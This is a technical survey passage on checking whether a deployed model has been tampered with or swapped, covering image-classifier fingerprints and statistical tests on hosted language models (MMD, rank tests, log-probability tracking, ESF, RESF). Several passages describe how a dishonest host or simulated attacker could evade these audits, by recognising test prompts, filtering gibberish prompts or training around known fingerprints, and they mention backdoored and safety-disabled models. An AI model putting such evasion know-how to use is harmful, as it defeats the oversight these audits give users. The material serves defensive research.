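A verifier can fine-tune copies of a model and keep the inputs whose answers change. In *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (2024), Chaoxiang He, Bai and others go further and adjust the inputs to increase those changes. According to Hoque and colleagues, their method, MiSentry, uses a collection of altered models and looks for inputs on which the original and the altered models disagree most. In outline, for M altered models with weights W₁ to W_M, the verifier solves

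maximise (1/M) Σ_j Div(f(W, x), f(W_j, x)), subject to α ≤ H(f(W, x)) ≤ β

Div measures how far two predictions differ, H is the entropy of the original model's prediction, and α and β are limits. The search starts from an ordinary image and changes its pixels. It uses meta-learning, or training on a range of examples of a problem so that the result also works on new ones. The aim is to find inputs that detect alterations missing from the collection.

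This approach doesn't assume that the best inputs lie on a boundary, or that tampering shifts the scores symmetrically. The search can select an input because real fine-tuning or pruning tends to shift the model's scores on it in one direction. However, the inputs may overfit the collection of altered copies. If every copy has been fine-tuned, the search provides no evidence about which inputs react to quantization. The verifier also has to make the copies and run them all at every step, which would take a lot of computation for a very large model.

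The Ecosyste.ms page for the *BIV Benchmark*, the software released with MiSentry, lists 16 ways to alter a model. They include fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, backdoors and distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the original. The list also includes unlearning, which removes the effect of selected training data, and online learning, which adds new data after deployment.

The limits α and β keep the inputs inconspicuous. An even ten-way tie has an entropy of 3.32 bits, which is unusual for a photograph that the classifier was trained to recognise. By default, MiSentry accepts only inputs whose entropy is between the 10th and 90th percentiles for ordinary images. Hoque and colleagues found that tighter limits lowered the flip rate on an ImageNet classifier with 30 altered versions. The rate was 26.8% with the full range of entropies found in ordinary images, 24.0% with the default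 limits, and 17.6% with limits at the 40th and 60th percentiles.

### SDBF: steep boundaries

Tampering can change the scores of two images by different amounts even when both are equally close to a tie, as with the dim and bright images in the classifier with two weights. Bai, Li and colleagues' method, steep-decision-boundary fingerprinting (SDBF), looks for inputs that are both close to a tie and on a steep part of the boundary, where a small change to the weights changes the scores a lot.

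Suppose the top class leads the second by 0.05, and tampering changes that gap by a normally distributed amount with mean zero. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the second class overtakes the first 0.6% of the time. If the image is on a steeper part of the boundary and the standard deviation is 0.1, this happens 31% of the time. At an exact tie, it would happen 50% of the time in both cases, so steepness helps only because searches stop slightly short of exact ties.

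The last layer of a classifier gives a clue to where the boundary is steep. Each class's score is z_i = w_i · h + b_i, where h lists the outputs of the neurons below, w_i the weights and b_i a constant. Changing the weights by Δw_i changes the score by Δw_i · h, so an image that activates those neurons twice as strongly gets twice the change. Strong activation can also produce large scores. Hoque and colleagues give the quantity that SDBF minimises as

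Var(z) − λ‖z‖

where z contains the scores of the K leading classes. The first term brings the scores together and the second makes them large, with λ setting the balance. The two aims are compatible because adding the same constant c to every score multiplies every exponential in the softmax by e^c, which cancels. Scores of (2, 2, 2) and (20, 20, 20) both give three classes a probability of one third each.

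Bai, Li and colleagues write in their supplement that the variance is maximised. This is probably a slip, since maximising it would separate the classes. They also explain that they use large scores because calculating sensitivity directly, as He and colleagues do, needs second derivatives, and common software can't do the calculation for a batch of images at once without mixing up their gradients. SDBF also spreads its inputs over different parts of the boundary. He and colleagues choose images that activate different neurons for a similar purpose.

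The supplement compares five methods on ImageNet using one input per test. The table shows detection rates in percent for five of the nine alterations. "Changed label" is tampering aimed at one chosen prediction.

| Method | Last layer fine-tuned | Unlearning | Changed label | Backdoor | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 35.4 | 43.1 | 50.2 | 67.1 | 81.2 |
| PublicCheck | 42.5 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
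| MiSentry | 84.9 | 86.6 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 92.5 |
| IBSF, K = 4 | 68.9 | 71.3 | 83.3 | 88.2 | 89.1 |
| SDBF, K = 4 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 87.1 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| IBSF, K = 10 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 91.5 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| SDBF, K = 10 | 91.4 | 93.9 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 94.7 |

SDBF's advantage over IBSF is largest where steepness should matter most, reaching 14 percentage points with four tied classes and gentle fine-tuning. With ten tied classes, the advantage drops to under three points. The two methods perform similarly on quantization and backdoors, which change the model more, with either four or ten tied classes.

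Bai, Li and colleagues tested SDBF on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool with small changes to an image and so smooths its boundaries, which could weaken SDBF. Detection was slightly worse at K = 2, and the search took slightly longer, but the method still worked well with more classes. Their explanation is that adversarial training smooths the boundary between a correct class and one wrong class, but does nothing specific to the places where three or more classes meet. They leave closer study to future work.

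### The methods compared

Most of the detection rates in this table come from the researchers who designed the methods. The last column gives the number of inputs needed for a 95% chance of at least one flip, based on the flip rates that Hoque and colleagues measured on their 270 altered classifiers. This calculation assumes that each input misses an alteration independently of the others.

| Method | Access needed to build it | Queries and detection | Tampering tested | Queries for 95% |
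|---|---|---|---|---|
| AID | Output scores | At most 4 for all eight kinds | Backdoors, poisoning, compression and others | |
| Bayesian optimisation | Original model | 8 for nearly 90%, in *Neural-BO* | 1,000 tampered models | |
| PublicCheck | Probabilities, or labels with a simpler search | 5 for 100% | Three backdoors, pruning | 9 |
| IBSF | Weights | 5 for 100% with large K | Two backdoors, pruning, a flipped bit, two single-image changes | 5 |
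| MiSentry | Weights and altered copies | 1 for 85–94% on ImageNet | The nine kinds listed for SDBF | 13 |
| SDBF | Weights | 1 for 91–96% on ImageNet, K = 10 | Fine-tuning, backdoor, changed label, unlearning, quantization, pruning, online learning, flipped bits, a different network | 5 |

Hoque and colleagues found much lower flip rates than the designers did: 49.4% for SDBF, 45.8% for IBSF, 29.4% for PublicCheck and 20.8% for MiSentry. MiSentry fell from close behind the leaders to well below PublicCheck. The two sets of experiments used different networks and alterations, which could explain much of the gap. But IBSF, MiSentry and SDBF share several authors, and Hoque and colleagues had no part in designing any of them. A verifier should therefore plan for the lower rates, not for near-certain detection with a single query. SDBF and IBSF, the two methods that tie several classes, still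 had the highest flip rates, which supports the main geometric idea.

The advantage of sensitive inputs over ordinary ones can disappear, Hoque and colleagues also found, if a dishonest host recognises them.

The methods differ in how much data they need. IBSF, SDBF and the method of Yin and colleagues need only the original model and some natural images to start from, which don't have to come from the training set. MiSentry also starts from natural images, but the verifier needs more data to make altered copies by fine-tuning, though not by pruning or quantization.

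Kuttichira and colleagues train their autoencoder on the model's training data. Wang and colleagues train theirs on a fifth of each dataset, separate from the images used to train the classifier, and take about 20 reference images from the rest. When they trained the autoencoder on 5% or 10% of the data, detection was similar, though the rebuilt images were worse. Bai, He and colleagues ran PublicCheck on ImageNet with an autoencoder that others had trained. An outsider can therefore use the method without the original training set if a suitable public autoencoder exists for the same kind of image.

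## From 2024: comparing a language model's answers with reference samples

The tests for image classifiers store a label and treat a different label later as evidence of tampering. That rule fails for a language model whose host draws each token at random. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models 30 times each to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while GPT-4o's answers ranged over 42, 37 and 57. If a verifier stored "42" for GPT-4o, a later "57" could still come from GPT-4o, and a later "42" could come from Qwen3-Max. A run of answers is more informative. If GPT-4o answers 42 a third of the time, it will give ten 42s in a row about once in 59,000 attempts.

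Setting the temperature to zero, so that the host always takes the most probable token, doesn't make the old rule work. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that hosted models' answers still vary at that setting. Its explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, is that the size of each batch of requests changes with the load. As with log probabilities, this slightly alters the tokens' scores. When two tokens nearly tie, the change can alter which one the host picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 queries at this setting to hosted copies of two small open models and to their own copies, and the answers never matched exactly.

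The verifier therefore has to compare two distributions. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same for the deployed model. The verifier collects answers from both models and tests whether they could plausibly come from the same distribution. The verifier chooses the test's false-alarm rate in advance, usually 5%. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a given alteration at that false-alarm rate.

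### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that needs only text from the deployed model. The verifier can generate the reference answers by running published weights, or use answers collected earlier from the same service. In the main experiments, the researchers asked each model to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, drew an average of ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, and cut off every answer at 50 tokens.

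They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}

The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages of k:

MMD = (average within the reference answers) + (average within the deployed model's answers) − 2 × (average between the two)

If the two models are the same, answers from one resemble answers from the other as much as they resemble each other, so the MMD is close to zero. Suppose the prompt is "The weather today is", each word is one token, and the verifier has three answers from each model.

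| Reference | Deployed model |
|---|---|
| sunny and dry | cold and wet |
| sunny and warm | cold and dry |
| sunny and dry | cold and wet |

The three pairs of reference answers agree at 2, 3 and 2 positions, an average of 2.33, and the three pairs of the deployed model's answers have the same average. The nine pairs that take one answer from each column agree at 11 positions in total, an average of 1.22. The MMD is 2.33 + 2.33 − 2 × 1.22 = 2.22.

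To find out whether 2.22 is large, the verifier can recalculate it for each of the ten ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three. The actual division gives 2.22 and none of the others gives more than 1.11, so a result this extreme has a probability of one in ten if the models are the same. With three answers from each model, no result could be extreme enough to reject the hypothesis that they are the same at the 5% level. Four from each would allow 35 divisions, which is enough in principle.

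The statistic depends only on how often each token appears at each position. It therefore could not distinguish a model that answers "sunny and dry" half the time and "cold and wet" the other half from one that splits its answers evenly between "sunny and wet" and "cold and dry". Gao, Liang and Guestrin also tried measures that would detect any difference given enough samples, such as counting identical answers. These had less power with small samples, since long answers rarely repeat word for word.

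With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power was 77.4% across quantized models and models with a watermark in their text. The test was much weaker when the only change was rounding the weights from 32 bits to 16. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the new training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This matters to a verifier who can't guess what data an attacker used.

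Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 hosted versions of Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024. They accepted either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights as the original and flagged a service only if it differed from both. Eleven failed. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures, and Perplexity failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Its answers also varied less than they should have, which a lower temperature could cause without any change to the weights. Each audit cost from under two cents to 93 cents. All of Together AI's services passed. Liang co-founded that company, as the paper discloses.

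A pass means only that the test found no difference on the prompts it used. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models and warned against treating a pass as proof that a reseller serves the model faithfully.

### A host that alters only some answers

A dishonest host can send most requests to the original model and the rest to a cheaper one. If a share q of the answers comes from the cheaper model, the difference between the two distributions is q times what it would be if all of them did. The MMD is a squared distance, so it is multiplied by q². If the host replaces 20% of the answers, the MMD is only 4% of its value under full replacement.

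Cai and colleagues tried this with Llama models and their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test did no better than chance. For the smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when all the answers came from the 8-bit version, which is hard to reconcile with the median power of 77.4%. The difference may be partly due to how the two groups judged significance. Cai and colleagues reshuffled the answers, whereas Gao, Liang and Guestrin drew fresh reference samples, which gives the test somewhat more power.

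Other tests that use only text did worse. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's writing from its quantized version's were right 49% to 52% of the time. Asking a model who made it reveals at best the family name, and a host can use a system prompt to make the model give a false one. A host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send those to the real model.

### Ranking each answer among answers from a trusted copy

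A verifier with the original weights can also calculate how unusual each of the deployed model's answers is. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do so as follows:

1. Send a prompt once to the deployed model and 100 times to a local copy of the original.
2. Score every answer. For each token, find its place in the local copy's list of possible next tokens, sorted by probability, and take the logarithm. The score is the average. If an answer's three tokens rank first, first and fourth, it scores (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3 = 0.46.
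3. Calculate the fraction r of the 100 local answers that score lower than the deployed model's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat for 100 prompts.

If the deployed model is the original, its answer is a 101st draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to rank anywhere among the other 100. The values of r should then spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model trained to favour words that are unlikely under the original would push the values towards 1, and a lower temperature would push them towards 0.

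To measure the unevenness, Zhu, Ye and colleagues sort the n values and compute the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i)]²

With four prompts, values spread evenly between 0 and 1 (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give a test statistic of 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the 5% threshold of roughly 0.45.

The prompts are real messages that people have sent to a chatbot, and the deployed model receives each only once. A host would find these prompts harder to notice than ten copies of the same request. The test also uses few paid tokens, because 100 answers of at most 30 tokens each come to at most 3,000.

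Zhu, Ye and colleagues compared their test with the MMD, giving each test 100 queries to the deployed model. They varied the share of answers that came from a quantized version and averaged each test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. A test that only guesses would have an average power of 0.05, equal to its false-alarm rate.

| Model | 4-bit, ranks | 4-bit, MMD | 8-bit, ranks | 8-bit, MMD |
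|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rank test was better at detecting 4-bit versions, though only barely better for Llama. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions. Both easily detected hidden system prompts written to disable a model's safety training, with the rank test scoring between 0.86 and 0.90.

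The main burden is generating 10,000 answers with a local copy of the model. Customers of a closed model have no such copy, and few customers could run one of a model as large as Kimi K3. Zhu, Ye and colleagues did not test a host that knows the method and uses the original model to answer prompts likely to produce unusual ranks.

### Tracking log probabilities

Sampling text is an inefficient way to estimate a probability. If tampering raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51, a verifier who counts how often the token appears would need about 20,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if the verifier knew the original probability exactly. With grey-box access, the verifier can see the log probability move from −0.693 to −0.673, and the only obstacle is that this value fluctuates slightly between requests.

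Chauvin and colleagues average out that fluctuation. They send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens that the service returns. They repeat this for the two models, or the two dates, that they want to compare. If ā_i is the average log probability of token i, and n tokens appear in all, the statistic is

S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i⁽¹⁾ − ā_i⁽²⁾|

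If one token's average moves from −0.70 to −0.75 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, then S = (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075. Reshuffling the responses between the two groups shows how often chance alone would produce a value that high.

The sensitivity test used 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The alterations were fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, in steps from barely perceptible to drastic. Each method's score is the estimated chance that its test statistic is higher for an altered model than for an intact one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a test based on 100 algebra questions 0.878, and Model Equality Testing 0.670. The margins of error for the first two overlap, but the gap between them is wider for slight changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of a thousandth of the weights,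 while a sixteenth had to be removed for the algebra test to do so and half for Model Equality Testing.

All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small addition to the weights. One step of LoRA changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments simulated the noise of a busy server by mixing in other people's prompts. A commercial service may also spread requests over different hardware, which could make its log probabilities noisier.

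At GPT-4.1's prices, sending "x" once an hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 a year for collecting one answer an hour to each of the 25 prompts in Model Equality Testing. Chauvin and colleagues chose "x" arbitrarily, and longer prompts did only about one percentage point better. Later methods choose prompts for their sensitivity, by computing them from the weights or searching for border inputs.

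A host can block the method by withholding log probabilities, as most do, or by refusing very short answers. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The low price allowed Chauvin and colleagues to query 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The rule therefore keeps false alarms rare but misses subtle tampering.

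They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services from seven providers. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the published weights to stay the same. Most of the monitored services ran open-weight models, but that probably explains only part of the difference. If OpenAI, xAI and Azure served only closed models, there were about 0.3 suspected changes per service per year for closed models and about 1.1 for open-weight models.

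Nobody has confirmed what happened in any of these cases, and in at least one the weights were probably unaltered. On a service run by Chutes, the tokens suddenly changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change in the software that converts text to tokens.

### One-word answers from 165 models

Bruckner tests whether a service is running the model it names, using one-word answers. The ten tasks include choosing a random number, letter, colour, animal or city, and flipping a coin. Each task is written in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 prompts. He collected 30 answers to each prompt from most of 165 models on OpenRouter, and 15 from the most expensive. The survey took 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

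To compare two distributions p and q, he uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where H is entropy in bits:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 or 37 equally often, their entropies are 0 and 1 bits, which average 0.5. The mixture of the two distributions has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

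Averaged over all the prompts, two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.14 and answers from different models by 0.46. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the test rejects 7.3% of honest services and accepts 7.3% of substitutes. A shorter version with 240 queries has an error rate of 9.5%. Either rate is too high to justify accusing a host after one test. The survey compared different models, not a model with a slightly altered copy, so it provides little evidence about whether the test detects subtle tampering. It also leaves out models that always reason before answering, because their answers come from a different process.

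When two providers served the same model, the typical distance between them was 0.23. In 10 of 34 such pairs, the distance was greater than between the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Exceeding this threshold doesn't establish Bruckner's claim that these pairs are further apart than two different models typically are. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was only 0.141 from an open Qwen model, about the distance between two halves of the same model's answers. Bruckner reports this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about intent.

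### Different answers from unaltered weights

A positive result shows that two distributions differ, not that anybody tampered with the weights or meant harm. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that unintentionally changed Claude's answers. From August 5, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, and a routine adjustment on August 29 made the problem worse. A faulty setting on August 25 occasionally made Thai or Chinese characters appear in answers to English questions. On the same day, new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

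Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It would also have been hard to detect with an outside test. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests, so the MMD would have been only 2.6% of what a complete switch would cause. The result would also have depended on who was testing, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

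Providers can also change a model's answers deliberately for innocent reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to make answers shorter, found that it harmed coding, and withdrew it four days later. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *DistDNA* that lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers slightly more than switching to another model from the same family.

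Hardware has a smaller effect, but sensitive tests can detect it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size and the number and type of graphics cards can all change answers at temperature zero, especially for models that reason at length. When Zhu, Ye and colleagues moved the same Llama model to another type of card, the rank test raised an alarm 9.4% of the time and the MMD 14.2%, compared with an intended rate of 5% for both. Formatting can also cause false alarms. The MMD flagged a hosted Mistral model every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Restoring the space lowered the alarm rate to 21%.

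Quantization changes the weights, but a host may have disclosed it, so the verifier has to decide beforehand which differences to accept. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this by accepting two levels of precision. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) counts an alarm as false only when the service runs the claimed model in a stated reference configuration.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) allows for some variation in the original model's answers. The method uses questions about obscure numerical facts, keeping those to which the original gives the same answer, right or wrong, under varied prompts and settings. It then measures how often the original still departs from its stored answers and takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate. If the estimate is 10%, a service that gives 16 different answers to 100 questions fails, because that many or more would occur by chance only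 4% of the time. The method detected all 155 substitutions of one commercial model for another of similar or lower price, with no false alarms in 16 trials, and an audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. However, the substitutes were entirely different models, and a test designed to allow for small differences may also miss light fine-tuning.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can certify what software and weights they are running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, using such an environment reduced output by less than 3%. The certification would show whether the weights are intact when the answers have changed, but the host has to agree to provide it. Without it, a customer can only ask the provider, as Chauvin and colleagues did when they wrote to four providers about suspected changes. xAI and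 Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

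## 2025: prompts computed from a language model's weights to reveal tampering

Tests that compare distributions use ordinary prompts. A slight change to the weights barely affects most answers to these prompts, so the tests need many answers. Two methods from 2025 compute prompts whose answers are likely to change if the weights are altered, as He and colleagues did with images in 2018. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, July 2025) presented efficient sensitive fingerprinting. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, November 2025) added a way to tell tampering from a changed temperature.

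Both papers call their tests black-box, but that describes only how the tests are run. Building them requires the model's weights, which is why Chauvin and colleagues class ESF as white-box. Neither method requires the training set or a training log. ESF starts from arbitrary text and RESF from random tokens, so the firm in the Bedrock case could build either test from the files it uploaded. A customer without the weights would depend on the model's owner to build the test. In both papers, the owner gives the finished prompts to a trusted third party.

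### Why ESF looks for a long hidden vector

Like the last layer of an image classifier, the last layer of a language model turns a list of numbers h, here called the hidden vector, into scores, one for each token:

z = Wh + b

W has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. As with the images in SDBF, tampering that adds Δw_i to row i changes token i's score by Δw_i · h, so doubling h doubles that change.

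Bai and colleagues define sensitivity much as He and colleagues did, as the square root of the sum of all squared slopes. The slope of z_i with respect to the k-th weight in its own row is h_k, and its slopes with respect to the other rows are zero. Each of the v rows therefore adds ‖h‖² to the sum, and

S = √v ‖h‖

The vocabulary size v is fixed, so the search only has to find prompts that maximise ‖h‖, the length of h. This takes less computation than maximising a gradient because it requires only first derivatives instead of second derivatives. On two graphics cards, computing one prompt for Llama-3-8B took 299 seconds and 66 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,017 seconds and 105 gigabytes when Bai and colleagues maximised the sensitivity to all the weights directly.

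Most tampering also changes earlier layers. Bai and colleagues argue that making one layer more sensitive makes the others more sensitive too, but their proof shows only that the ratio between two layers' sensitivities stays within fixed limits. If the limits were 1 and 100, one layer's sensitivity could double while another's fell. Better evidence comes from their experiment on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, in which the whole model's sensitivity rose when they raised the last layer's.

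### Checking answers against a list of fifty tokens

A large S means that the scores move, but the answer may stay the same if one token is far ahead. ESF therefore needs a check that reacts when less likely tokens change places. It uses the fact that many hosts sample only from the K most likely tokens:

1. Treat the tokens of a source text as vectors and adjust them repeatedly in the direction that lengthens h.
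2. Do this for 2,500 texts and keep the 500 most sensitive prompts.
3. For each prompt, record the 50 tokens that the original model considers most likely to come first in its answer.
4. Send the deployed model a few of the prompts, once each. If the first token of any answer is not on that prompt's list, report tampering.

The verifier also needs the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to find the first token in the returned text.

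If the host samples from the top 50 or fewer, an intact model should never produce an unlisted token. The cut-off acts as a decision boundary, because a slight change in the scores can move the 51st token into 50th place and make it a possible answer. The check works well with a prompt that makes hundreds of tokens almost equally likely, because small changes then reorder the list. Variations in the arithmetic could also reorder it, and the paper does not test an intact model on different hardware.

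### Choosing prompts that lie far apart

Like the sensitive images, even a very sensitive prompt misses some changes, in this case those perpendicular to its hidden vector. Prompts with similar hidden vectors miss the same changes, so ESF selects prompts that are far apart. It draws the first at random from the pool, then repeatedly adds the prompt whose nearest selected neighbour is farthest away. If two prompts are already selected, a candidate at distances 5 and 6 from them is chosen over one at distances 9 and 2, because its nearest neighbour is 5 away rather than 2.

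Bai and colleagues tested this on a Qwen-2.5-0.5B model with a backdoor trained into its last three layers. One prompt detected the backdoor 47.6% of the time, so two would have detected it 72.5% of the time if their misses were independent. Two random prompts detected it 61.6% of the time, while two chosen to lie far apart detected it 88.2% of the time. The rule may help both by covering different directions and by favouring the most sensitive prompts, since long vectors tend to lie far from the others. The proof offered for the rule doesn't help separate these effects, because it treats an upper limit on the length of h as a lower one.

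### What ESF detected

Bai and colleagues tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights: two from the Qwen 2.5 family, two from Llama 3, and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. In the backdoor versions, 500 of the examples contained a trigger and a fixed wrong answer. The researchers trained all the weights, only the last three layers, or a small LoRA addition. They also quantized the models to 8 and 4 bits.

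With one prompt, the detection rate ranged from 43.4% for an 8-bit Qwen model to 100% for Llama-3-8B with all its weights fine-tuned. With five prompts, the lowest rate across all models and kinds of tampering was 99.2%, for the 8-bit version of Mistral 7B. When another of the five models replaced the original, five prompts detected the replacement at least 99.8% of the time.

The 99.2% depends on how the host samples. Bai and colleagues kept the list at 50 tokens and varied the host's settings for the backdoored Qwen-2.5-0.5B. One prompt detected the LoRA version 98.8% of the time when the host chose from at most 10 tokens, but 62.2% of the time when it chose from up to 100. This may be because fine-tuning puts new tokens at the very top of the ranking, where narrow sampling picks them more often. Five prompts still detected at least 96.8% of the backdoors in the widest setting.

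False alarms appeared only in that setting, because an intact model could then choose tokens ranked 51st to 100th. The paper reports a false alarm rate of 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. These figures can't both be right if one unlisted token is enough to report tampering. The first of the five prompts is drawn at random, as the single prompt is, so adding four more can only raise the rate. If errors were independent, the rate with five prompts would be 45%.

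Bai and colleagues also gave half of the prompt pool to a simulated attacker, who trained the altered model so that its answers to those prompts stayed within the recorded lists. Those prompts then detected nothing, but the other half worked almost as well as before.

### What a normalisation layer leaves to maximise

The search for a long h runs into a feature of the models themselves. Virtually all widely used language models rescale the hidden vector just before the last layer, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, explain. In the most common scheme, the model divides a raw vector x of d numbers by the root of their mean square:

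x̂ = x / √(mean of x_i²)

The result always has length √d, apart from a tiny correction that prevents division by zero. The model then multiplies each number by a learned gain γ_i, giving h_i = γ_i x̂_i, and some models also add a constant.

The direction of x̂ affects ‖h‖ because the gains differ. If all the gains were equal and there were no added constants, every prompt would give the same ‖h‖, and ESF would have nothing to maximise. With d = 2 and gains of 1 and 3, x̂ = (1, 1) gives h = (1, 3), which has length 3.16. Turning x̂ to (0, 1.41) keeps its length the same but gives h = (0, 4.24), which has length 4.24. This is the maximum, because ‖h‖ can't exceed √d times the largest gain.

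ESF can therefore only turn the vector towards the coordinates with large gains. In an experiment on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 1,000 steps of this search raised ‖h‖ from about 1,800 to about 2,500. By the formula for S, the same change to W moves the scores 1.4 times as far. Tampering in earlier layers also turns a short raw vector x further than a long one before the model rescales it, but ‖h‖ does not measure this effect.

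A factor of 1.4 seems too small to explain ESF's detection rates by itself. Part of the sensitivity may come from how strange the prompts are. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is for a model, roughly as the number of equally likely tokens at each step. It averaged 20 for ordinary 20-token extracts and 5.6 million for ESF's prompts. After such gibberish, no next token may be clearly likely, which would spread the model's probability over many tokens and make the top 50 easy to reorder.

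A host could also filter out such prompts easily. Bai and colleagues added a term to the search that keeps each prompt close in meaning to its source text. This lowered the perplexity to 66, but a single prompt then detected tampering only 27.6% of the time, and five prompts together 93.4% of the time. The drop fits the idea that strange prompts detect tampering better, although the extra term also limits how far the search can lengthen h.

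### From KL divergence to the slope of the entropy

RESF starts from the evidence that each answer provides. If the original model gives answer y with probability p₀(y) and the altered one with probability p₁(y), the evidence for the original is log(p₀(y)/p₁(y)). Its average over the original's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ_y p₀(y) log(p₀(y)/p₁(y))

If tampering changes a 50–50 choice to 60–40, D is 0.02. The verifier can't calculate D in advance because it doesn't know p₁, but for a small change Δ to the weights,

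D ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which depends only on the prompt and the original model. If Δ has a fixed length and a random direction, the average of D is proportional to the sum of F's diagonal entries, called its trace:

tr F = Σ_y ‖∇p(y)‖² / p(y)

Here ∇p(y) contains the slope of answer y's probability with respect to each weight. Calculating the trace exactly takes a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. Hu and colleagues replace it with the gradient of a single number, the entropy H, measured here with natural logarithms. For a vocabulary of |V| tokens, they show that

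tr F ≥ ‖∇H‖² / (log |V|)²

One step of the proof is wrong because it relies on |1 + log p(y)| being at most log |V|, but log p(y) has no lower limit. The inequality still holds for any vocabulary of at least three tokens, so a prompt with a steep entropy gradient is guaranteed to have some sensitivity to tampering. A prompt can also be sensitive when its entropy gradient is zero.

An intact model's answers also vary more when its entropy is high, which could cause false alarms. RESF therefore subtracts a penalty, with λ setting its weight:

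J = S − λH, where S = ‖∇H‖

The search first adjusts 20 vectors freely for 500 steps, then spends 200 steps replacing them with real tokens that preserve as much of the sensitivity as possible. The ESF paper doesn't explain how its method turns the adjusted vectors back into tokens.

### The trade-off between low entropy and high sensitivity

The two parts of J conflict, which is easiest to see with only two possible tokens. Let s be the gap between their scores, so that the leading token has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Then

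‖∇H‖ = s p(1 − p) ‖∇s‖ and tr F = p(1 − p) ‖∇s‖²

‖∇s‖ is the steepness, or how fast the gap changes as the weights change. The table gives both quantities for a steepness of 1.

| Leading token's probability | Entropy H | Entropy gradient ‖∇H‖ | Fisher trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.160 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.140 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

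Entropy is highest at an exact tie, so its gradient there is zero, even though each answer is then most informative. RESF therefore avoids the ties that Yin et al. and IBSF looked for. The entropy gradient is steepest when the leading token has a probability of about 0.82, and the penalty pushes the search towards even more certain answers.

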